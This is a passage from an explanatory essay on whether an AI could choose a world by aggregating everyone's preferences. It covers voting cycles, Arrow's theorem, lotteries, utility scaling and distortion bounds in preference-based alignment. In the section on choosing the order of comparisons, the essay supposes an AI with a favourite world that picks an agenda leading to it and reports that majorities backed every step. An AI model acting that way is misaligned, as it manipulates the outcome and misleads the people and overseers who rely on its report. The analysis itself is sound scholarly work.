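Ye and colleagues also tested Chiron on four kinds of questionnaire that they had left out when training it to predict individuals. Its accuracy was 39% on these, compared with 52% on familiar kinds. The other models' scores fell too, so the new questions were probably harder, but Chiron's lead over the best of them shrank from about ten points to two. Most of the gain from training on human answers did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

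Those questionnaires still asked people about their own personalities and interests. A world with a radically different economy or family life is much further from anything in the training data, and nobody has real answers to compare with the predictions. Someone could describe such a world to people and ask what they think, but their answers would depend on the description and on how well they could imagine living there.

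Imam used his model to predict how passengers would react to the months-long closure of part of a metro line. Given a standard estimate to start from, the model predicted that 11.8% of affected passengers would change their behaviour beyond taking another route, compared with 45% without that estimate. The closure hasn't happened, so nobody knows yet which figure is closer, but Imam has recorded the 11.8% prediction to check later.

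A city can learn from a bad forecast about a metro line and make a better one next time. An AI choosing a world for everyone could first test its predictions on small changes and learn a lot about how people respond to them. But it wouldn't know whether its error rates would be the same for a very different world until people were living in it.

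## When majority preferences contradict one another

Even if an AI overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly how every person ranked every possible world, it might find that majorities contradict one another, as in this version of the valley.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Dam | Park | Farms |
| Bill | Park | Farms | Dam |
| Cara | Farms | Dam | Park |

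Ann and Cara prefer the dam to the park, and Ann and Bill prefer the park to the farms. But Bill and Cara prefer the farms to the dam, so whichever world the AI chooses, two of the three people would prefer another. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Nobody is confused, and the AI isn't missing any facts. If it kept moving to whichever world a majority preferred, it would cycle through the three worlds forever. If every move cost money, everyone would end up poorer than if it had stopped at any of them.

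### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet five conditions that each seem reasonable. Any such rule we used in place of majority voting would therefore violate at least one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks only this condition |
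|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting, used only where preferences can't produce a cycle |
| Social ordering | The result is a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties | Majority voting |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers x to y, x ranks above y | A fixed ranking that ignores everybody |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y | The Borda count |
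| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's preferences prevail every time, whatever the others want | Copying one person's ranking |

The proof uses the same three rankings as the valley example. A group is decisive if the collective ranking places one option above another whenever every member of the group does. The Pareto condition makes the whole population decisive. The proof shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group.

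Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts. Everyone in one part has Ann's ranking, everyone in the other has Bill's, and everyone outside the group has Cara's. The whole group prefers the park to the farms, so the collective ranking puts the park above the farms. If it also puts the dam above the farms, the people with Ann's ranking have prevailed against everyone else, because only they prefer the dam to the farms. If it doesn't, the farms rank at least level with the dam, so the park must rank above the dam, which only the people with Bill's ranking want. Either way, one part of the group has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of options.

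The independence condition lets us extend this result to other pairs. Suppose the people with Ann's ranking prevailed on the dam against the farms, and that there is also a railway, which they rank below the farms. Everyone else puts the farms first and can rank the dam and the railway either way. The collective ranking puts the dam above the farms, because the people with Ann's ranking prevail on that pair, and the farms above the railway, because everyone agrees. The dam must therefore rank above the railway. By independence, people's opinions of the farms can't affect that result, so the people with Ann's ranking also prevail on the dam against the railway, however everyone else ranks the two. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes this smaller group decisive. We can keep dividing the group until a single person is decisive, which makes that person a dictator.

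Knowing everyone's actual preferences would not necessarily let an AI escape Arrow's theorem. Ian Little and Paul Samuelson objected decades ago that Arrow's conditions concern how a rule behaves across many preference profiles, when it only has to deal with the actual one. But in 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single profile, provided that it contains enough variety. Their versions replace independence with neutrality, which means that if people divide over x and y exactly as they divide over z and w, the rule must treat the two pairs alike.

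Samuelson thought neutrality was absurd, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that supports him. If Peter is rich and Paul is poor, Paul wants to take some of Peter's money and Peter doesn't. If Paul is rich and Peter is poor, their preferences about taking Peter's money are the same, so a neutral rule must give the same answer in both cases. An AI could reject neutrality and favour the poorer man, but it would then be judging worlds by more than how many people prefer them.

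We could instead relax the demand for a consistent ranking. Allan Gibbard studied rules that keep strict preferences consistent but not necessarily ties, so x could tie with y, and y with z, while x ranked above z. He proved that if such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, every member of some group has a veto. If that group is all of humanity, a single person who prefers world y to world x can stop the AI from ranking x above y.

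Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, conclude that any acceptable rule based on rankings has to give up some independence, so its ranking of two options can depend on which others are listed. This happens in the original valley example, with three dam supporters and two park supporters. The Borda count put the park ahead of the dam by seven points to six, but without the farms on the list, the dam would win by three to two. An AI using this rule could therefore reverse its ranking of two worlds because it had considered a third.

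Giving up independence also allows many rules, which can pick different winners. Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters who prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here overrides the narrowest majority, picks B. The AI could know all 23 rankings perfectly and still not know which rule to use.

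### Why worlds are worse than candidates

An AI choosing among all possible worlds must consider every way of dividing things among people, whereas an election has a short list of candidates. Suppose Ann, Bill and Cara have 100 units of wealth to share, and each wants as much as possible.

| Ann | Bill | Cara | Who prefers this to the previous division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | Ann and Bill |
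| 75 | 0 | 25 | Ann and Cara |
| 34 | 33 | 33 | Bill and Cara |

Three majority decisions lead from a nearly equal division to a very unequal one and back again. A majority can overturn any division among three people, because at least one person must have something, and the other two can always gain by taking it and sharing it.

Requiring a larger majority wouldn't solve this. Imagine 100 people who hold 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 units. The richest person drops to one unit, and everyone else gains one. Ninety-nine people prefer the new division, which has the same set of shares as before. After 100 such changes, everyone has their original share again.

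These cycles depend on people caring mainly about their own shares. If Ann and Bill both preferred equality to taking Cara's wealth, the equal division could remain unbeaten. But for almost any world, there is another that differs only in who owns what. If most people compare such worlds by what they would get, an AI that considers every possible world will hardly ever find a Condorcet winner.

### One dimension and several

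Cycles can't occur when people's preferences are single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, one person might want a dam to be 20 metres high and another might want 60, but each prefers heights closer to their own ideal.

Suppose each voter likes a dam less the further it is from their favourite height, in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is then a Condorcet winner. It beats any lower dam because the median voter and everyone else who wants a dam at least as high form a majority. It beats any higher dam because the median voter and everyone else who wants a dam no higher also form a majority. There is therefore a Condorcet winner even when people disagree about the best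 height, as long as they disagree only about height.

The five people in the original valley example had single-peaked preferences, with the park between the dam and the farms. Ann, Bill and Cara don't, because each of the three worlds is somebody's last choice. Whichever world we put in the middle, somebody likes it less than the two at the ends.

Most worlds differ in more than one respect. Suppose a town has to set two budgets, and each person prefers whichever pair of budgets is closest to their ideal pair on a graph. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, explain Charles Plott's 1967 finding that a Condorcet winner in this case requires a special symmetry. With five people, for instance, one person's ideal could be in the centre, with the others' directly north, south, east and west of it. If the eastern person's ideal moves slightly north, three people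 prefer a small step almost due north from the centre, and there is no longer a Condorcet winner. Real populations are very unlikely to have such exact symmetry.

Without it, the cycles can spread almost everywhere. Richard McKelvey first studied this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) and proved a more general version in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). In the later paper, he assumes that people's utilities change continuously from one option to the next, and that no two people have the same preferences even within a small region. Except under very restrictive conditions, a chain of majority decisions can then lead from almost any option to almost any other.

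In one such chain, Ann wants no change to either budget, Bill wants 6 million more for buses, and Cara wants 6 million more for parks.

| Change in bus budget (millions) | Change in park budget (millions) | Who prefers this to the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | |
| +3.9 | +3.9 | Bill and Cara |
| +3.9 | −3.8 | Ann and Bill |
| −3.8 | −3.8 | Ann and Cara |
| +9.7 | +9.7 | Bill and Cara |

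Four majority decisions have raised both budgets by 9.7 million, although all three people would rather have kept the first proposal. This is possible because two people are equally happy with a point and its mirror image across the line joining their ideals. They therefore both prefer a point slightly closer to the line than the mirror image is over the original point. By changing which two people form the majority, we can move further and further from what anyone wants.

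McKelvey points out that a ranking built from such chains would be of little use. If we counted one world as at least as good as another whenever a series of majority decisions led from the second to the first, nearly every world would tie with nearly every other.

Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that this exaggerates the power of someone who controls the order of votes. Their argument uses the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing people's ideal points in half. A majority never prefers a point that is more than one diameter further from the circle's centre than the current one. When the circle is small, moving far from the centre therefore takes many votes, while moving back is much easier. That should limit a committee chair, who can hold only so many votes. An AI that works out the votes itself could make millions of comparisons, so it has less protection from accidentally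 following a long chain of majority preferences away from the centre.

### Choosing the order of comparisons

A similar problem can arise with only four worlds. Let *x* be a dam with a footpath, *y* the same dam without one, *a* the park, and *b* the farms. Each ballot below ranks the worlds from best to worst.

| Ballot | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | x | y | b | a |
| Bill | a | x | y | b |
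| Cara | b | a | x | y |

Suppose the AI starts with x and compares its current choice with one new world at a time. Bill and Cara prefer a to x, so it switches to the park. Ann and Cara prefer b to a, so it switches to the farms. Ann and Bill prefer y to b, so it switches to the dam without a footpath. A majority supports each switch, but all three people prefer x to y.

The AI could compare these worlds in 24 orders. The park wins in ten of them, the dam with a footpath in six, the farms in six, and the dam without a footpath in two. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome, as with the votes on the town's three projects. An AI with a favourite world could choose an order that leads to it and truthfully report that a majority had supported every step.

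The AI could also influence the result without meaning to, through the way it groups the worlds it compares. To search a huge number of worlds faster, it might divide them into batches, find the majority's choice in each, and then compare the winners. In the valley cycle, if one batch contains the dam and the park, and another contains the park and the farms, the dam and the park win their batches and the dam wins the final comparison. If the first batch instead contains the dam and the farms, the farms and the park win their batches and the park wins the final comparison.

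An AI can improve on a committee by remembering every comparison and checking its final choice against all of them. It would then reject y, because everyone prefers x to y. However, x, a and b would still form a cycle, so the AI would need something other than majority preference to choose among them.

### How often cycles occur

If every possible ranking were equally likely, the chance of a cycle that leaves no Condorcet winner in a very large electorate would be about 9% with three options and about 49% with ten. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely.

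Real elections are far from random. Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which 424,413 people had rated up to nine parties or candidates. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking and compared every pair of options. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that prevented a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but that cycle disappeared when the researchers adjusted for voters who were under-represented in the survey. Only five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates had a cycle, including cycles below the winner.

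Close contests didn't make cycles much more likely. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the GreenLeft party by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have produced a cycle, but that would have taken about 16 more people who ranked GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66 third, and only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking. Most people with other rankings would have offset the change or helped reverse only one of the results.

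Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles mainly to ideology. People tended to rate a party lower the further it was from their own position on a left–right scale, and they rarely ranked the party in the middle last. Few electorates have perfectly single-peaked preferences, but many come close enough to avoid cycles.

Some evidence points the other way. Barbaro and Kurella cite earlier studies that found probable cycles in Denmark's 1994 election and the 2016 American election. Desai and Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no party that strictly beat all the others, although each had at least one unbeaten party. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports Andrew Myers's analysis of polls on a voting website that he runs. Among the non-political polls, 83% of those with at least ten votes had a Condorcet winner, as did 98.8% of those with at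 least 300.

These results are encouraging for an AI choosing among a few familiar options, but they don't show that cycles would be rare among all possible worlds. One of the nine parties in a survey can be the Condorcet winner even if a majority would prefer some policy that none of the parties proposed. Parties also don't propose every possible division of a country's wealth, and we would most expect cycles among those divisions. McKelvey's theorem is therefore compatible with the election results.

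Some political scientists see an advantage in cycles. If any winning coalition can lose to another, today's minority has a chance of winning next time and the majority has a reason not to treat it too badly. But if an AI chose one world permanently, the minority would have no later chance to win.

### Whether discussion makes cycles rarer

If cycles arise because people see the options in different ways, discussion might help. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using nine deliberative polls that covered 13 issues with three to five options each. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced information, and bring them together for a weekend to discuss the issues in groups and question experts. The researchers then interview them again with the same questions.

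For each issue, the researchers put the options in the order that made the largest share of participants' preferences single-peaked, and recorded that share. On seven issues that had received little public attention, such as how to supply Texas with electricity, this share rose by 14 percentage points on average, from about 49%. It rose by 12 points on three issues of medium prominence. On the three best-known issues, which included the future of the British monarchy, it fell by less than one point. People may already have discussed those issues so much that another weekend of discussion made little difference.

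On average, participants' first choices became slightly more divided, so they seem to have moved closer to agreeing on what the disagreement was about, not on which option was best. The increase was larger among people who knew more about the issue at the end (15 points) than among those who knew less (5 points), which suggests that participants were learning and not just copying politicians they liked.

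List and colleagues measured how close preferences were to being single-peaked, not how often discussion removed an actual cycle. In their computer simulations, a Condorcet winner was more likely when preferences were closer to single-peaked. But the winner also changed after discussion in eight of the 13 cases. An AI that simulated public discussion, as Leike proposed, might therefore find a clearer majority, but for a different world than the one most people preferred before. Someone would then have to decide whether to count people's views from before or after the discussion.

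Agreeing on one dimension is also much harder when comparing whole worlds than when deciding on an airport or a power station. People who care about liberty, equality, nature and religion may have no reason to treat any of these as the one that matters. Discussion would help Ann, Bill and Cara divide the 100 units of wealth if it led them to judge each division by how equal it was, but not if each still wanted the money for themselves.

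### Choosing by lottery

An AI could respond to a cycle by choosing at random, with probabilities that reflect the sizes of the majorities. Write m(i, j) for the number of people who prefer world i to world j minus the number who prefer j to i, and pᵢ for the probability of choosing world i. The probabilities form a maximal lottery if

Σᵢ pᵢ × m(i, j) ≥ 0 for every world j.

A lottery over worlds can be chosen so that no world would be expected to win a majority vote against a world drawn from it. Such a lottery always exists when the list of worlds is finite, because finding it is equivalent to finding the best random strategy in a two-player game. Each player names a world, and the player whose world wins the vote scores the margin of victory.

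If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin of the vote between the other two. The dam, the park and the farms each get a probability of one third. So do x, a and b in the footpath example, while y, which everyone likes less than x, has a probability of zero. For the 23 voters that Conitzer and colleagues describe, the probabilities are 7/11 for B, 3/11 for A and 1/11 for C. B is the most likely winner because the widest margin is C's seven-vote win over A.

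Choosing a world by lottery removes the influence of the agenda and treats people fairly before the draw. But the draw selects only one world, and a majority may still prefer a particular alternative to it.

They can also ignore people's attitudes to risk. For the 100 units of wealth, one maximal lottery gives each person a random share between 0 and 66.7 units, with every amount in that range equally likely. An equal division would give everyone 33.3. Each person has an even chance of doing better or worse than that in the lottery, so the vote count treats the lottery and the equal division as tied. If Ann, Bill and Cara all dislike risk, however, they would all prefer the equal division. (A later section considers what a lottery could do to a minority.)

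A similar idea already exists in AI training. An ordinary reward model can't represent a cycle, because it gives each response one score, and if x scores above y and y above z, x must score above z. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly with pairwise preferences. A preference model predicts what share of people would prefer one response to another. The language model then learns to produce responses that do as well as possible against the strongest competing model:

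maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

Here π and π′ are two models' probabilities of giving each response, and P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. At the solution, no competitor's responses win more than half the time. If everyone has a strict ranking, the solution is a maximal lottery over responses. In practice, a model can train against versions of itself. But if it trained only to beat its latest version, it might keep going round the cycle, so training methods need some way to settle on a mixture, such as averaging over earlier versions.

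Random choice is better suited to a language model's answers than to choosing a world, because a model answers many times, while an AI would choose the future only once. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that varying a model's answers to a controversial question could be fairer, because any single answer will leave something out. A chatbot with a million users could give each of three answers about a third of the time.

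### Choosing several winners

In the valley cycle, the AI could offer both the dam and the park. Only Cara would prefer the farms to both, so no majority would reject the whole list. The list is a Condorcet winning set, which means that a majority of voters does not prefer any single outside option to all of its members.

In *A Few Good Choices*, Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) proved that five options are always enough, however many voters and candidates there are. Earlier work had reduced the number from 32 to six. Some elections need at least three, and the paper leaves open whether three or four would always be enough.

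The proof gives a more general guarantee. For any number β between 0 and 1, there is a set of k options such that the share of voters who prefer any given outsider to the whole set is at most

β + (1 − β)^k.

With k = 5 and β = 0.33, the limit is about 46.5%, which is below a majority. With four options, the best choice of β gives a limit of about 53%, so this proof doesn't cover that case. With ten options, the limit falls to about 30%.

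A shortlist of five out of a million worlds would be very useful for a public vote. But each voter may like a different world on the list, and majorities among the five can still form a cycle. In the wealth example, the list could be one world in which Ann has all 100 units and another in which Bill does. Neither of them could do better than their favourite, so no majority would prefer another division to both worlds. But two people would have nothing in whichever world the AI created.

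Song and colleagues have in mind committees, prizes and research grants, where there can be several winners. Several worlds could also win if people could live in separate communities of their own choosing, but not if they all have to live in the same place.

### Asking what a majority would accept

Mahendra Prasad argues in *Resolving Majority Rule's Irrationality* that it is a mistake to equate majority rule with following majority preferences. He takes it to mean that a decision needs the majority's consent, an idea he finds in Locke, Rousseau, Condorcet and Rawls. One way to apply this is approval voting, in which people approve as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. Approvals can't form a cycle, because each option gets a single total.

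Prasad claims that this approach extends the standard arguments for majority rule, including May's theorem, from two options to many. He mainly argues that majority rule can be interpreted in several ways and that the paradox defeats only one of them. He doesn't insist that approval voting is the correct interpretation.

Approval voting avoids the paradox, but it needs information that rankings don't contain. If Ann, Bill and Cara each approve their top two worlds, all three worlds get two approvals. If Ann becomes stricter and approves only the dam, the park falls to one approval and the other two worlds still tie with two. If everyone approves only their favourite, no world has majority approval. The rankings are the same in all three cases, so an AI that knew only the rankings couldn't tell which case applied.

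The AI would therefore have to work out which worlds each person would accept, and that depends on what the person compares them with. Someone might accept any world better than the present one, or only worlds close to the best that a superintelligent AI could provide. If people compared every proposal with the present, thousands of very different worlds might each win almost everyone's approval, and a few people's doubts could decide which world had the most support. Under a stricter standard, support would differ more between those worlds, but perhaps none would have majority consent.

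## Adding up strengths of preference instead of counting heads

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. If an AI also knew how strongly each person felt, it could add up everyone's utilities and choose the world with the highest total. Totals are numbers, so ranking worlds by them can't produce a cycle. A world that everyone prefers to another has a higher total, no one person decides everything, and the comparison between two worlds depends only on people's utilities for those two. Adding utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions, as long as a unit of one person's utility equals a unit of another's.

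Without that condition, it isn't enough to know how strongly each person feels on her own scale. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, credit d'Aspremont and Gevers with showing in 1977 that Arrow's result comes from treating people's utilities as incomparable.

An AI could learn a person's scale from her choices between gambles. In the original valley, a dam supporter gave the dam 10, the park 9 and the farms 0. If those numbers are right, she is indifferent between getting the park for certain and taking a 90% chance of the dam with a 10% chance of the farms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising her expected utility. Her choices determine the numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit,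 which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The size of the unit matters when adding different people's numbers, but the zero point doesn't, because raising all of one person's numbers by five raises every world's total by five.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three assumptions, a weighted sum is the only possible collective ranking. Each person's preferences between gambles must meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and so must the collective ranking. The collective ranking must also respect agreement: it treats two gambles as equal if nobody prefers either, and it favours a gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. It must then rank worlds by

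W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is person i's utility for world x and wᵢ is a positive weight.

An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose one world gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bill 0, another gives Ann 0 and Bill 1, and a third gives each of them ½. Tossing a coin between the two unequal worlds also gives each of them ½ on average, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the equal world. The collective ranking must then place the two options level, which means the equal world must be worth the average of the two unequal ones. A formula that multiplied the utilities would break this rule, because it would value the equal world at ¼ and the unequal ones at 0.

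Some critics reject the assumptions for this reason. If the two unequal worlds are equally good, the theorem makes the coin toss no better than favouring Ann. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer, because it gives Bill a chance. Amartya Sen questioned whether numbers derived from gambles measure strength of feeling. A dam supporter who turns down an 80% chance of the dam to be sure of the park may love the park, or she may just hate risk. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and a later section considers what happens when they don't.

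Even if we accept every assumption, the theorem doesn't supply the weights. We could double all of Ann's utilities and halve her weight without changing the ranking, so her weight means nothing until someone chooses a unit for her utility. In the valley, the park beats the dam by 47 to 30. We could count each unit of a dam supporter's utility k times as much as a unit of a park supporter's without changing anyone's choices between gambles. The dam would then get 30k and the park 27k + 20, so the dam would win whenever k was more than 6⅔.

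### The search for a common unit

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued over this problem in connection with CEV. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lukeprog (2011) suggested that neuroscience offered a way past the theorem. On this view, the brain encodes preferences cardinally, and their natural unit is the number of times a neuron fires per second.

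Wei Dai, a commenter, replied that economists already work with cardinal utilities and that Arrow's theorem isn't the main difficulty. Infinitely many utility functions, with different zero points and units, represent each person's preferences equally well, and there is no obvious way to combine one person's set of functions with another's. A brain may happen to use one of these functions, but Wei Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to give people influence on that basis. Another commenter imagined someone who altered his own brain to multiply all his utilities by 100. His choices would stay the same, but he would have 100 times as much weight in any total. Scott Alexander worried that firing rates track wanting more closely than approving. For the man with the Doritos, they might record his craving and miss his wish to eat fewer.

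*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous post on the same forum, argues that Arrow's problem returns even with cardinal preferences. It relies on a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, which extends Arrow's result to cardinal utilities if the aggregation rule must also be continuous. Continuity means that tiny changes in preferences never make the result jump. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked what "allegedly goes wrong" if everyone has a utility function and we just add them up, ignoring scaling.

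Two other commenters, Nisan and Qiaochu Yuan, pointed out that the theorem doesn't cover that case. Kalai and Schmeidler treat each person's zero point and unit as arbitrary, so a rule can't rely on them. The rule must choose a unit for each person, for instance by rescaling her utilities so that her best option scores 1 and her worst 0. But the unit then depends on which options are on the list.

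In the valley, for example, stretching gives the dam 3 points and the park 4.7 when all three worlds are on the list. If we remove the farms, the park becomes the worst option for the three dam supporters, so its score from each of them drops from 0.9 to 0. The dam now wins by 3 to 2, although nobody's feelings about either world have changed.

If people's utilities already share a unit, they don't need to be stretched and the problem disappears. An anonymous commenter who had defended the post conceded this. Qiaochu Yuan also doubted the theorem's definition of continuity, which treats a person who cares very slightly as far from a person who doesn't care at all.

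Adding up strengths of preference is mathematically sound, but someone has to choose the common unit, and a bad choice could give a few people enormous power. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains so much more from everything than other people do that the total is highest when the monster gets it all. The commenter gwern noted that people would have a strong incentive to become utility monsters, just as they have an incentive to stuff ballot boxes.

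Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on outcomes, which rules out utility monsters. People could also pay to prevent an outcome. If the park supporters had to spend some of their money blocking the farms, removing the farms from the list would leave them more to spend on the park. Yudkowsky therefore saw nothing wrong with letting a losing option affect the result. This is a reasonable defence of giving up independence, but equal budgets are also a choice of scale, and using them assumes that each person deserves the same total influence, however much or little she has at stake.

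### One person against eight billion

Another way to give everyone equal influence is to rescale each person's utilities so that everyone's have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the person's mean. The method comes from work mainly about how one person should weigh rival moral theories. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers what would happen if an AI applied the method to billions of people.

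Suppose there are 10²² possible options and Bob values only one of them. He gives that option a utility of 1 and every other option 0, so the variance of his utilities is about 10⁻²² and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 10⁻¹¹. To raise the variance to 1, the AI must multiply his utilities by 10¹¹. His favourite option is then worth 100 billion units more to him than any other.

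An ordinary person rates many options close to the best and many close to the worst, because small changes to a wonderful or terrible world hardly alter how good it is. If half the options are near the top of her scale and half near the bottom, setting the variance to 1 puts the two groups about 2 units apart. For eight billion such people, these gaps add up to about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ units. Even if all of them consider Bob's option the worst possible, his preference outweighs theirs by about six to one.

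The exact numbers depend on how people's utilities are spread, but a wider spread gives little protection against Bob. If ordinary people's best and worst options were 20 units apart instead of 2, they would together outweigh him when there were 10²² options. He would need 100 times as many options as before to beat them, but seven more yes-or-no features would multiply the number of options by 128. The method becomes dangerous when an AI applies it to a vast number of possible worlds. With only ten options, as in many ordinary decisions, Bob would have less than twice an ordinary person's influence.

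Other scales would treat Bob differently. The table assumes 1,048,576 worlds, one for each combination of 20 yes-or-no features, and an ordinary person who likes half of the worlds equally and dislikes the other half equally.

| What the AI makes equal | Bob's gap between best and worst | Ordinary person's gap | People needed to match Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
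| Variance | 1,024 | 2 | 512 |
| Sum of utilities, with the worst at 0 | 1 | 1/524,288 | 524,288 |

Equalising the gap between everyone's best and worst worlds stops Bob from dominating, but it favours people who find nothing very terrible. Suppose Ann and Cara care equally about the valley, but Ann finds the worst conceivable world so horrifying that her scale is ten times as long as Cara's. Dividing each person's preferences by the length of their scale makes Ann's views on the valley count a tenth as much as Cara's.

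Rough comparisons can still settle some questions. In the valley example, the park has the higher total unless a dam supporter's unit is worth more than 6⅔ times a park supporter's. A difference that large may be implausible among five people disagreeing about a valley, and anyone who thinks so can choose the park without knowing the exact rate. It is harder to limit how much more one person could have at stake than another when the choice is among all possible worlds.

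### What votes leave out

Votes can't provide a common unit for comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Even if such a unit exists, votes can't show which option has the higher total. If 60 people in every 100 vote for world A and 40 vote for world B, world B could still have the higher total if its supporters' preferences are strong enough.

| | Gain to each A voter from having A instead of B | Loss to each B voter | Total effect of choosing A |
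|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides care equally | 5 | 5 | +100 |
| The minority cares more | 1 | 5 | −140 |

Under the Boltzmann formula, the inconsistencies in a long record of one person's choices reflect how strongly she feels. But developers usually train AI systems on a few answers from each of many people, and often discard the information about who gave which answer.

Once the answers are mixed together, very different populations can produce the same vote shares. With β = 1, A gets about 60% of the votes if everyone prefers it by 0.41 units. A also gets about 60% if seven people in ten prefer it by 1.77 units and the other three prefer B by 5. A is better by 0.41 units per person in the first population and worse by 0.26 in the second. Vote shares don't reveal this difference because a person's chance of choosing their favourite can't rise above 100%. Increasing a preference from 2 units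 to 5 raises that chance only from 88% to 99%, so it changes the vote share little.

If F(t) is the chance of choosing an option that is better by t units, Halpern and colleagues show that for every F except a straight line, some pairs of populations produce identical vote shares but have different average utilities. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't distinguish them.

### How much counting heads can cost

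The true best option may be unidentifiable without the AI's choice being much worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss as distortion: the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility available and the average utility of what the rule chooses. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume Boltzmann choices with the same β. If each person answers one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

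(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options, however many people answer. This is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10.

The proof uses a minority with strong preferences and a majority with weak ones. In an example with β = 5, 19.9% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The rest give the special option 0 and every other option 0.1. When the special option is compared with any other, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority, whose members don't care much, chooses it 38% of the time, so it gets 50% of the votes. The other options also tie with one another, because nobody prefers one to another, so no rule can find the special option except by luck. Yet its average utility is 0.199, about two and a half times the 0.080 average of each other option. Making the majority care even less, and adjusting the minority's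 size to keep the votes tied, brings this ratio up to the bound.

Gölz and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries, described earlier, achieve the best possible guarantee. For the Borda count they showed only that the distortion lies between about β and a multiple of β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reduced that upper limit to twice the best possible guarantee. They proved the same limit for the Copeland rule, which chooses the option that wins the most majority contests. This limit does not depend on the number of options. Here are the results for β = 5 and 1,048,576 options.

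| Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 2.5 |
| Borda count | At most 5.1 |
| Copeland rule | At most 5.1 |
| Plurality (most first choices) | At least about 73 |
| A random person's first choice | At least about 1 million |

The Copeland result matters most for the majority proposal, because a Condorcet winner wins all its contests and is therefore always the Copeland winner. If people's choices are fairly noisy, following the majority can't be disastrous on average. Alipour and Goyal also proved that any non-random rule using only the majority relation has a distortion of at least about five-eighths of β when β is large, compared with half of β for a maximal lottery. An AI that recorded only which side won each comparison, and not by how much, would therefore do worse than one that made the best use of the same votes.

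These guarantees get weaker as people's choices become more reliable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that perfectly reliable choices carry no information about intensity. Suppose 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at 0, and always choose A, while the other 49% value B at 1 and A at 0, and always choose B. Following the majority gives an average value of 0.0051, while B would give 0.49, about 96 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the majority's gain from A shrinks towards zero. So if an AI replaced people's hesitant answers with firm predictions of their preferences, it would remove the only evidence of strength that the votes contained.

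Distortion describes the worst case, and the loss may be much smaller with real preferences. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning, the training method based on maximal lotteries, had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group it served worst. Their own method, which can recommend different coffees to members of different groups, reduced this to 1.08. It guarantees Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The method would be useful for a chatbot with many users, but an AI choosing one world for everyone can't vary its choice by group.

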